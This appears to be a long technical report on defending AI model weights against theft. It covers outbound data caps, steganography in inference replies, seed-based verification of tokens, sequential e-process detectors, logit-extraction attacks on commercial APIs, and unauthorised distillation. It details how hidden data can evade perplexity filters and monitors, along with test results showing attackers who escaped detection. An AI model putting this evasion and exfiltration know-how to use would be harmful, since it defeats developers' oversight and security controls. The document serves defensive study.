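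The researchers favoured a watermark as a defence. This is a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. It takes a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. It doesn't prevent theft, but it could help a developer identify a stolen model and the server it came from. The researchers didn't test it against a thief who tries to remove it. Their own repair of the small compressed model used about 800 times as much training as the watermark was shown to survive, so a thief might destroy the watermark by following their method.

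### Anthropic's outbound limits

Anthropic introduced limits on outbound data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the secure systems that hold the weights, as one of more than 100 security controls. If unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is taking the weights, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic hoped to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to take the weights undetected, even for an attacker who had compromised a large part of its systems.

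The 2025 version was therefore weaker than the hard cap in the SL5 draft. It relied on noticing the theft, and Anthropic did not publish a figure for the limit. In its full report on the safeguards, Anthropic called the control experimental and treated attacks by states that specifically target the company as out of scope. It also said that it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limits were a step in that direction. The work had an immediate benefit because staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems, and why, before they could set any limits.

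Outsiders cannot easily tell how much tighter the limits have become since then. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) has redactions, partly to avoid revealing too much to attackers about current protections. Another 2026 Anthropic report disclosed a security incident that the company contained within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The incident did not reach the company's core networks, so it is little evidence of how well the limits work. But the response time helps show how much a limit matters. In 90 minutes, a thief sending out data at 1,000 GB a day could take 62 GB, most of a 1 TB model compressed to a fourteenth of its size. Under a cap of 10 GB a day, the thief would get about 0.6 GB in the same time.

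### The dispute over rate limits

Experts interviewed by RAND for its 2024 report disagreed strongly about output limits. Some thought the limits were incredibly useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and impossible to apply without severely harming that work. How useful and how disruptive the limits are depends mostly on how much data a system has to send out compared with the size of the model, and the two sides may have had different systems in mind.

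The supporters' case is strong for an internal research cluster, because researchers mostly need results, which can be small. RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour allows 3.5 GB a year, so stealing even a model compressed 14 times would take 20 years. But RAND also suggests a more generous scheme in which each researcher gets 1 GB a month and up to 50 accounts have a quota. A thief would then need six years to take the compressed model through one account, but only six weeks through all 50. The quota would also restrict legitimate work. If each prompt produces 20 MB of raw activations, as in the earlier example, a researcher would use up her monthly quota after 50 prompts.

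The sceptics' case is stronger for a public service. RAND's SL4 cap would limit a 1 TB model to sending out 137 MB a day, enough to give about 4,600 people ten pages each. A large provider would have to exceed the cap by a factor of thousands or turn away nearly all its customers. It could cap each data centre or server separately, but a thief who controlled several could take a different piece of the model from each.

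A looser cap, set a little above normal traffic, is inexpensive and still has some value for a public service. It removes the spare capacity, so a thief has to either hide the weights in real replies or interrupt the service and risk being noticed. How much this slows the theft depends on how well the developer can detect hidden data. The cap also has to leave room for growth, since otherwise it would cut off paying customers when a new product became popular.

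Training spread over several sites does not meet the SL5 draft's condition. The sites usually exchange regular updates containing one number for every weight, so an uncompressed update is about as large as the model. Sending one under RAND's SL4 cap would take 20 years. The developer could instead treat all the sites as one protected system and cap only the data that leaves it, but would then have to trust the long-distance links between sites. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that anyone can secure such links against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

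## Checking responses for hidden data

A public service has to send replies even under the upload limits that Redwood Research described. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues estimated that inference servers output about 1 TB of tokens a day. An attacker who has taken over those servers can hide pieces of the weights in the replies, and an accomplice with a customer account can extract them.

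Replies that carry hidden data can look normal. Suppose the attacker and his accomplice agree that "big" stands for 0 and "large" stands for 1. Wherever either word would do, the attacker picks the one that matches the next bit of the stolen file. With many such choices, a good scheme can hide almost as many bits as the reply's entropy, a measure of how much the model's wording could have varied.

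### Why filters miss hidden data

A provider could search replies for suspicious patterns, such as long strings of digits. This catches an attacker who sends the weights as plain numbers, but the attacker can avoid detection by mapping each number to a word.

A perplexity filter is slightly better. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so a string of unrelated words scores high and the filter flags it. But the attacker controls the model and can use only words to which it assigns a high probability. If "big" and "large" are both likely, the attacker can encode data in the choice between them and keep the perplexity low.

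In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) showed that a measure of this kind is easy to evade. They used the average surprise per token to detect a provider secretly serving a cheaper, compressed version of a model. When they adjusted the compressed model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are, the average returned to normal and the detector did little better than guessing.

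Theory also gives a reason to doubt that a better filter would solve the problem. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 proof that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, for every filter that runs in reasonable time there is some hiding scheme whose output it flags hardly more often than honest text. The scheme may be slow to run, and the entropy of the honest text limits how much data it can carry. A defender can therefore make progress by reducing that entropy, so that each prompt has very few acceptable replies.

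### How a random seed fixes the reply

A language model's randomness comes from a seed, a number from which the computer generates all the "random" numbers it needs. Anyone who has the seed, the prompt and the weights can work out which token the model should have chosen at each step.

Many servers choose tokens with the Gumbel-max trick. The computer turns a random number *u* between 0 and 1 into noise, −ln(−ln *u*), adds it to the model's score for a token, and does the same for every other token with a fresh *u*. The token with the highest total wins. Here is an invented example for the text "The cat sat on the", at a temperature of 1 (other temperatures multiply the noise):

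| Next word | Model's score | *u* | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2.0 | 0.405 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| sofa | 1.5 | 0.666 | 0.9 | **2.4** |
| roof | 0.3 | 0.225 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

Over many seeds, "mat" would win 56% of the time, "sofa" 34% and "roof" 10%, matching the probabilities that the scores imply. With this seed, "sofa" wins. If the attacker sends "mat" instead to encode a 0, a perplexity filter would not flag it, because "mat" is the most likely word. But someone who recomputes the totals can see that the total for "mat" is 0.3 lower than the total for "sofa".

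Token-DiFR, a scoring method used in both papers, is based on this gap. Karvonen and colleagues use the gap itself, capped at a maximum. Rinberg and colleagues convert it into the likelihood that small numerical errors would have given the token the highest score. If errors typically shifted each score by 0.1 (an invented figure), "mat" would outscore "sofa" about 2% of the time, and "roof" almost never would.

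### Logging, sampling and recomputing

Rinberg and colleagues build a monitoring system around this score:

1. The API server, which passes messages between customers and the inference server, logs every prompt, reply and seed, along with the version of the model and code.
2. A secret random process selects some of the logged replies and sends them to an isolated verification server with a trusted copy of the model.
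3. The verification server runs the prompt and reply through the model together. At each position, it takes the preceding text as given and works out which token the seed should have produced.
4. It scores each token in the reply and flags those that are too unlikely. The provider sets the threshold beforehand using honest traffic.
5. Security staff combine the flags by user, machine or period and investigate anything unusual. They might slow down an account or take a server offline.

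The third step processes the existing reply instead of writing a new one for comparison, because a single different token would make the two texts diverge. This is also faster, since a model can process existing text in parallel, typically three to ten times faster than it can write the same text.

The provider needs to check only a small random sample of replies. If 1% of replies carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. Rinberg and colleagues assume an average message of 2 KB, so 1 TB a day is 500 million messages. If an attacker tampered with only one message in a million, those messages would rarely appear in the sample, but the attacker could steal at most 1 MB a day.

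Checking a sample of replies after they have gone out can't stop a very fast theft. Ten thousand compromised servers could each send a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone reads the alert. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a provider could also hold replies until they pass and regenerate those that fail, but this would require checking every reply and would make customers wait. A cap on outbound data gives staff more time to respond.

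### Why honest replies don't match exactly

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

AI chips round the results of a vast number of additions, so changing the order of the additions can slightly change a model's output. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the service is, can change this order. So can a different chip or different software. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny change can also send a token through a different part of the network.

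These differences rarely affect the choice of token. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens matched when the seed was the same. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and mapped where the replies diverged. About 95% of the points on the map had only one next token. When they repeated this with Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, the figure was 99.8%, so most of the variation probably comes from running a busy service on many machines.

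The remaining variation lets the attacker hide data. If "mat" and "sofa" have totals of 2.400 and 2.401, an honest server might choose either, so the attacker can choose whichever one encodes his data. With two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions, he can send an average of 0.02 bits per token, or ten bits in a 500-token reply.

A provider could try to remove the variation. Karvonen and colleagues note that researchers at Thinking Machines Lab eliminated much of it on fixed hardware by making the calculations independent of batch size. The verifier could then check for an exact match, but large providers use a mix of chips and software. As a partial solution, Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the server settle near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. Two machines might still disagree about what counts as a near-tie, though this should happen less often.

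### A mathematical limit on hidden data

Rinberg and colleagues define the problem as a game between an attacker, an accomplice and a warden who checks replies. The attacker gets a random seed and a random string of *n* bits, which stands for a piece of the compressed weights, and writes a reply of up to *ℓ* tokens. If the warden flags the reply, the attacker loses. Otherwise, the accomplice reads it and tries to reconstruct the string, and the attacker and accomplice win only if every bit is right. The warden knows the seed, and in the basic version of the game the accomplice does too.

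The warden measures how surprising the reply is, given the seed. A reply with probability *p* has a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits, and the warden flags it if the average is more than *τ* bits per token. Theorem 5.1 limits how much the attacker's chance of winning can exceed a blind guess, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ:

P(win) − 1/2ⁿ ≤ (2^(*ℓτ*) − 1) / 2ⁿ

A reply of *ℓ* tokens passes only if its probability is at least 1/2^(*ℓτ*), where *τ* is the threshold in bits per token. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(*ℓτ*) replies can pass. An attacker who wants to send an *n*-bit string therefore has at most 2^(*ℓτ*) different messages to represent 2ⁿ possible strings. With 500 tokens and a threshold of 0.08 bits per token, he can send about 40 bits. If he tries to send 50, his chance of success is about one in a thousand.

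This holds no matter how the attacker hides the data, provided the warden has the right probabilities. In practice, the warden has to estimate them from a model of the rounding errors. The theorem also bounds the false-alarm rate, but at any useful threshold the bound is greater than 100%, so the provider has to measure the rate.

Rinberg and colleagues prove tighter limits that apply if the accomplice doesn't know the seed and some extra conditions hold. One limits the attacker to little more than 0.02 bits per token if he has little time to search for convenient replies and 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens. Another, which they describe as tighter still, gives 0.86 bits per token with the same figures, so its formula probably contains an error. Both limits assume that near-ties occur independently, and an attacker might find prompts that produce more of them.

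### What the tests found

Rinberg and colleagues tested the system on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each model, they generated replies of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, then counted how many tokens the verifier would have accepted at each position. The number of acceptable tokens limits what any attacker could send.

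The likelihood score alone didn't work well enough, because about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens from the 30-billion-weight Qwen model got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second check of the token's rank in the model's raw scores, before the noise is added. An unlikely token counts as "suspicious" if it ranks near the top (in the top eight for the main result) and "dangerous" if it ranks lower.

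For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this limited an attacker to less than 0.5% of the information they could otherwise send, a slowdown of at least 200 times. The baseline is presumably an attacker who can send any token. With a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, each token can carry 16 bits, so 0.5% is 0.08 bits per token.

The false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the system wrongly calls dangerous, is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as 10⁻² (1%) in their abstract but as 10⁻² percent (0.01%) in their list of contributions. One of their plots measures it in percent, which suggests the lower figure is correct, but no table confirms this. The difference matters in practice because a provider that outputs 1 TB of text a day produces 250 billion tokens, at four bytes per token. If it checked 1% of them, it would get 25 million false flags a day at the higher rate and 250,000 at the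 lower one.

Their example of a theft that takes 200 days instead of one has a smaller error. They give the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the calculation works only with gigabytes.

Compression removes much of the gain. In the theft-time formula, the slowdown reduces the usable share of traffic from 100% to 0.5%. For a 1 TB model and 1,000 GB of traffic a day, the times are:

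| Compression | No checks | With verification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day | 200 days |
| 4× | 6 hours | 50 days |
| 14× | 1.7 hours | 14 days |
| 16× | 1.5 hours | 12.5 days |

The 16-fold compression figure comes from Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, but 4- to 14-fold compression is more plausible given the tests described earlier. Two to seven weeks is therefore a more realistic estimate than 200 days. That gives security staff time to act if they notice something else is wrong, but a patient attacker could finish while the model is still valuable.

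These times assume that the accomplice can read every reply the service sends. In the text-only service that Brown and colleagues modelled, he sees only the replies to the attacker's fake accounts. If verification cut the stolen share of those replies from 10% to 0.5%, a theft with 14-fold compression would take nearly 24 years instead of 430 days. The time needed therefore depends heavily on how many accounts the attacker can create and whether he can intercept other people's replies.

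On the other hand, the 200-fold slowdown assumes that, without verification, the attacker could send complete gibberish. An attacker who already disguises the data as normal text sends much less per token, so verification slows him down by a smaller factor.

### Combining evidence from many replies

Rinberg and colleagues leave open how a provider should combine the scores of many tokens into one decision. Raising the alarm at the first token flagged as dangerous would cause too many false alarms, because even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce about seven in 70,000 honest tokens. A provider needs a way to accumulate weak evidence without eventually flagging every honest server.

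The usual statistical tests don't work for this because they are valid only if someone decides in advance when to look. If a provider ran a separate test with a 1% false-alarm rate on each of 250 honest replies, it would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) uses an e-process instead. An e-process is like the running total of a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the server is dishonest, at odds that give him no expected profit if it is honest. If the server is honest, Ville's inequality (1939) implies that he has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, however long he plays. The provider can therefore check the total after every reply and raise the alarm if it reaches $200.

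Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues bet on mismatches between the reply and the recomputed tokens where the seed produced a clear winner, since rounding errors can rarely explain those. Betting on any mismatch would not work, because 41% to 87% of honest replies contained at least one, depending on the model. They set seven thresholds for how clear the winner has to be, run a separate bet on each and average the results.

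After each reply, they multiply the winnings on a bet by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if not, *q* is a cautiously high estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and *λ* is the stake, which depends only on earlier replies. Suppose *q* is 0.1 and *λ* is 3. A mismatch multiplies the winnings by 3.7, and a reply without one multiplies them by 0.7. If an honest server produces mismatches 10% of the time, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If an attacker produces them half the time, the winnings on this bet typically reach $200 after about 11 replies.

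The researchers tested four models and used 250 honest replies from each to set the thresholds and estimate the honest rates. Allowing for errors in those estimates raises the limit on the false-alarm probability from 0.5% to 1%. They then resampled to create 1,000 sequences of 250 replies for each attack.

The first attacker didn't know the seed. He hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits of data per token by choosing among tokens with similar raw scores, but couldn't tell which choices would clash with the noise. The e-process detected him in every sequence, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and never raised a false alarm. The simple first-dangerous-token rule missed him every time because his tokens ranked too high to count as dangerous, and it raised a false alarm on every honest sequence. The simple rule, which Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose themselves, did poorly, but this doesn't contradict the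 limits that Rinberg and colleagues calculated.

The second attacker knew the seed and could see exactly where the near-ties were. At each one, he sent the correct token for a 0 and the runner-up for a 1, and everywhere else he sent the correct token. He was much harder to catch. The table gives his rate in bits per token at three levels of caution, and how often the e-process caught him within 250 replies:

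| Model | Most cautious | Middle | Least cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0069: 0% | 0.0182: 46% | 0.0357: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103: 6% | 0.0258: 100% | 0.0474: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0096: 0% | 0.0238: 0% | 0.0464: 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0068: 0% | 0.0165: 0% | 0.0304: 0% |

The attacker almost always escaped detection on two models, both mixtures of experts. Even without hidden data, their replies contained more mismatches, including some where one token clearly scored highest, so his changes stood out less. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't conclude that mixtures of experts are harder to protect in general, because four models with different software are too few to tell.

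In these tests, the attacker stole only about 270 bytes over 250 replies, at 0.0304 bits per token. He could continue indefinitely without being caught if he kept mismatches below the rate estimated for honest replies, because the e-process gains evidence only when mismatches exceed that rate. The estimates had to be very cautious because they came from only 125 replies per model. A provider with millions of honest replies could estimate the rates much more precisely, which might expose some of the attacks that the tests missed.

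If an attacker could keep up that rate in every reply of a service that sends 250 billion tokens a day, he would need almost three years to steal a 1 TB model, or 75 days with 14-fold compression. But if he already had an encrypted backup of the weights, he would need only the decryption key, and a 256-bit key would fit into about 30 replies of the length in the test.

The attacks in these tests would not work unchanged against some major providers. The accomplice needs the probabilities of the most likely tokens to decode the message, and Anthropic's main API doesn't return them. OpenAI doesn't list them as a feature of GPT-5.6, and Google is phasing them out for Gemini 3. An accomplice could still use a slower code that can be read from the text alone.

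### What the provider has to trust

All these results depend on several parts of the system being out of the attacker's reach. The assumptions fail in different ways.

**No side channels.** The verifier checks which tokens a server sends but not when it sends them. If an attacker could signal one bit per token by sending each token slightly early or late, he could leak more than ten times the limit of 0.08 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending replies at a steady pace and padding their length. A device outside the inference server would have to do this, since the attacker could switch off any timing control on the server itself.

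The verification server has to be honest, because an attacker who controls it can approve every reply. It also has to hold a complete copy of the weights, so it is another target for theft. However, it is easier to protect than the inference servers because it can be slower, run simpler code and send out only its decisions. If it checked five million replies a day and sent one bit for each, its output would total 625 KB a day. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest giving it to a separate team or running it inside a trusted execution environment. But if the verification and inference servers use the same chips or software, one flaw could compromise both.

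An inference server that writes its own logs could record a legitimate reply and send a different one, so the logging has to happen outside the server, on the only route to customers. To protect the records cryptographically after that, Rinberg and colleagues propose a Merkle tree, which combines them into one short code that changes if anyone alters a record. A Merkle tree can't detect a record that was false from the start.

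If an attacker knows which 1% of replies the provider will check, he can hide stolen data in the other 99%. It is safest for the provider to choose which replies to check after the inference server has sent them, using random numbers that the server can't see or influence.

An attacker who can choose seeds can hide data in replies that pass the check. He could generate 1,024 replies with different seeds and send the one that matches the next ten bits of his message. That reply would pass because the model really produced it. This method is slow and takes a lot of compute, but if he could set the random numbers for each token separately, he could make almost any plausible reply pass. Rinberg and colleagues therefore want a trusted system to generate the seeds and limit retries. They also advise against letting customers set seeds, although part of their threat model allows it.

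The provider has to calibrate the e-process to normal behavior during a period when it knows the server is uncompromised. If an attacker is already on the server, his changes become part of the baseline. The provider also has to recalibrate when it changes its software or when customers start asking different kinds of questions, both of which happen often at a growing company.

Neither of the two studies of hidden data tested its detector on a frontier model or a live commercial service. Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to check five public services that offer Llama 3.1 8B, but only for differences from a reference copy of the model, and with randomness turned off. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues processed one request at a time, which removes much of the variation that batching causes. None of the three groups tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service by having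 a small model suggest tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Rinberg and colleagues think their method could handle it if the server recorded more information, but some versions of speculative decoding accept more than one possible token, which would give an attacker more room to hide data.

### Costs and alternatives

Recomputing a small sample of responses is cheap. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens. At $3 per million, regenerating 1% of 250 billion daily tokens would cost $7,500 a day, and checking tokens costs less than generating them. The main expense is probably building and guarding a second system that holds the weights.

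The same check also finds ordinary faults, which gives providers a reason to run it. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts. In their tests, Token-DiFR could distinguish a model stored at four bits per weight from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and the method sometimes missed a slight change in sampling temperature when the provider and verifier used different chips.

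A zero-knowledge proof would give a much stronger guarantee. It is a cryptographic proof that a computer did a calculation correctly, which others can check without repeating the calculation or seeing the secret data. However, these proofs take a long time to create. For a single token from Llama-2-13B, a small model from 2023, a system called zkLLM takes 986 seconds to commit to the calculation and 803 seconds to prove it. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 23 days and 18 days for these two steps for a 2,000-token reply. At this speed, one machine would need about 140,000 years to prove 1% of a large provider's daily output.

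Activation fingerprints use far fewer resources. The inference server sends the verifier a short summary of the model's activations, and the verifier recomputes the activations and compares them with the summary. One method, TOPLOC, records the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer. Karvonen and colleagues developed a more compact method, Activation-DiFR, which combines all the activations into a few numbers. To detect a subtle change in how a model stored its intermediate results, Activation-DiFR needed about 0.3 bytes per token when the server and verifier used the same type of chip, compared with about 0.6 for TOPLOC. In the hardest test with different chips, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

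Fingerprints can reveal a compressed or substituted model after a few tokens, but they don't show how the server chose the tokens. An attacker can write a reply full of stolen data, run it through the genuine model and send the fingerprints, which will match. The verifier still has to check the tokens against the seed to catch this.

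## Copying a model through its API

Recomputing replies can expose a server that tampers with them, but it doesn't stop a customer from collecting genuine replies and learning from them. If the API returns enough of the scores the model used to produce each reply, the customer can calculate some of the model's weights. If it returns only text, he can still train another model on that text to behave similarly. Both methods use replies that the provider meant to send, so they require no break-in, and a cap on outbound data hardly slows them.

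### How scores reveal the last layer

A language model's last step turns a list of numbers, the hidden vector, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits. The step is a single multiplication:

*z* = *Wv*

where *v* is the hidden vector, *W* is a grid of weights and *z* is the list of logits. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. In Meta's original LLaMA models, *z* has 32,000 numbers, while *v* has between 4,096 and 8,192, depending on the size of the model. The logits therefore can't vary freely, and an attacker who sees enough of them can work out how long *v* is.

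Here is an invented model with four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. The attacker sees only the scores.

| | Weights in *W* (secret) | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector (secret) | | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 4, 3 |
| Score for "mat" | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Score for "sofa" | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Score for "roof" | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Score for "moon" | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

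Each score for prompt C is the sum of the scores for A and B. Any further prompt would also give some mix of A's and B's scores, such as twice A's minus B's, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. The attacker can conclude that the hidden size is two.

Columns A and B also give him a version of the last layer. In his version, the weights for "mat" are 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 0, but it produces the right scores if it gets different hidden vectors. For prompt C, the real layer receives (4, 3) and his copy needs (1, 1). He has recovered the layer only up to a linear transformation, meaning that he has *WG* instead of *W*, where *G* is an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. He can't find *G* from the scores, because a model with *WG* as its last layer and its earlier layers adjusted to match would produce identical outputs.

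Real models round their numbers, so no column is an exact mix of the others. The attacker can handle this with singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the independent patterns in a grid of numbers and measures the strength of each. The strength drops sharply after the last real pattern, because the rest are only rounding errors.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on six open-weight models whose hidden sizes were public. For five of the models, their estimate was within one of the true size. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

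### Getting the scores out of a commercial API

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the full logits. OpenAI's API gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a "logit bias" between −100 and 100 to the scores of up to 300 tokens, to make those tokens more or less likely.

An attacker could combine the two features. He added a large bias *B* to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token *r* that would normally have come first. The bias also changed the log-probabilities by an unknown amount, but by the same amount for every token, so it dropped out when he compared two of them:

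*zᵣ* − *zᵢ* = *yᵣ* − *yᵢ* + *B*

Here *z* is a logit, *y* is a log-probability that the API returned, and *i* is one of the four boosted tokens. (Carlini and colleagues print a minus sign before *B*, apparently by mistake.) For example, if the bias is 20 and the log-probabilities are −12 for *r* and −1 for *i*, the unbiased logit of *r* is 9 higher than that of *i*. The attacker then moved on to the next four tokens.

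At four scores per query, copying the last layer of a model with 50,000 tokens and a hidden size of 1,024 takes about 13 million very short queries. This sounds like a lot, but the queries were cheap. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed that they had found the right hidden size each time:

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of copying the last layer |
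|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues write at one point that they copied the layer of all five models, but their detailed results list that step as skipped for the last three, to protect the weights. They deleted the data afterwards.

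Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 full sets of scores from gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI's API gave slightly different answers to the same query, so they used the gap between the scores of two unbiased tokens to tell which version of the answer they had received.

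The patterns became weaker between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Developers usually choose powers of two, so Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096 and that about 500 corrupted outputs had inflated the result. Models of that hidden size typically have around seven billion weights, though a mixture of experts could have many more. The guess remains unconfirmed because OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the hidden size.

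### Why the attack stops at the last layer

The last layer has a small share of a model's weights. In LLaMA 7B, it has 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), less than 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-weight version, the last layer has about 0.4% of the weights.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers. It depends on the last step being a plain multiplication, whereas the earlier layers contain nonlinear steps, so their outputs aren't simple mixes of one another. Researchers have copied every layer of small networks by changing the input very slightly and observing how the output changes. That doesn't work on a commercial language model, partly because its input is a series of tokens, such as "mat" or "sofa", with nothing in between.

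The attacker might be able to recover *W* itself. Providers often store weights in four or eight bits each, so most choices of *G* would give numbers that don't fit the storage format. Finding the right *G* is extremely hard in general, although it might be easier for a particular model.

The method therefore has little direct value to a thief. It reveals the model's width, which hints at its size, but Carlini and colleagues said that learning the last layer had no immediate practical consequences. They considered the method important because it was the first to extract precise information about the weights of a deployed language model.

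Later work has advanced the theory of model stealing more than practical attacks. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) shows that an attacker can use queries to efficiently copy any model in a class that includes hidden Markov models, a simple kind of language model. But "low-rank" here is a condition on the probabilities of entire texts. It is much stricter than having a narrow last layer, and a modern language model need not meet it.

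*What do your logits know?* (2026) shows that a model's scores can also reveal details of the input that the user hadn't asked about, such as attributes of the background. Simple classifiers recovered these details better than chance, even with only the top 20 logits and as few as 100 examples. This is a privacy problem for anyone who shares a model's scores, but it doesn't help a thief get more of the weights.

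### What the providers changed

Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the attack before publishing it, and both companies changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already made one such change in 2023, when it stopped customers from getting log-probabilities for every token of their own prompts. That feature would have revealed many sets of scores in a single query.

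The attack is still possible if an API stops returning log-probabilities but lets customers set a logit bias. A customer can raise a token's bias until the model chooses it, and the bias required shows how far behind the token was. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available. Finlayson and colleagues also point out that an attacker has to do the part that needs the most queries only once. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, the first few thousand sets of scores take about 20,000 queries each. After that, the attacker can work out a complete new set from about 800 queries.

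Removing the logit bias is more effective, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover the full scores without it. But honest customers used it to block unwanted words or to force answers into a particular format. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of these uses and still stop the attack. They also suggested that the provider add extra columns to *W* and feed them random noise too weak to affect the answers. This change made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024 instead of 768.

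Customers also lose a way to check which model they are using when they can't see probabilities. The scores a model can produce are so distinctive that Finlayson and colleagues could tell apart checkpoints of the same model. A customer could use them to check whether the provider had quietly updated the model or was serving somebody else's open-weight model in breach of its licence. Finlayson and colleagues thought these benefits outweighed the harm and recommended no change to the APIs, but providers have tended to withhold the probabilities. This seems reasonable for frontier models as long as customers have some other way to audit what they are buying. Withholding them makes little difference to the other method of copying, however.

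### Training on another model's answers

Distillation is a common and often legitimate technique. Developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, calls the original model the "teacher" and the copy the "student". The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

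The student reads a prompt and the teacher's answer, and at each position predicts the next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual choice more likely. If the student gives that token a probability *q*, its penalty (the loss) is −ln *q*. Over many answers, the average penalty is

−(*p₁* ln *q₁* + *p₂* ln *q₂* + … )

where *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's. The average is lowest when the two match. In the earlier example of the cat, the teacher chooses "mat" 56% of the time, "sofa" 34% and "roof" 10%. A student that gives each word a third has an average penalty of 1.10. One that has learned the teacher's probabilities has an average penalty of 0.92.

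Plain text is enough for distillation because sampling the teacher's answers many times shows roughly how likely each word is. If "mat" has a probability of 56%, it appears about 560 times in a thousand answers to the same prompt. If the API returned the probabilities, the student could learn them from one answer. Withholding them therefore makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it. In practice, the distiller also cares more about good answers than exact probabilities, and a good answer is useful even if seen only once.

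Answers that include the model's reasoning are more useful for training a copy. If the question is 17 × 23, a student model trained only on the final answer, 391, has to find a method on its own. If its training data also includes the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 3 = 51 and 340 + 51 = 391, it can learn the method from them. For a difficult problem in mathematics or programming, the reasoning might be thousands of tokens long and include mistakes that the model corrected. This is presumably why distillers have gone to some trouble to get the reasoning.

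A distiller can use even very short replies. Many developers now improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. A strong model can write the tasks or score the attempts, and a score can be as short as a number out of ten.

The copy's weights differ from the original's, so the distiller can't use them to study the original's internals or build on its training. The copy learns best what the distiller asked about and may remain weak elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the copies described in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) don't have the full capabilities of the American models. A copy may also lack the original's safeguards, since a distiller has little reason to collect refusals.

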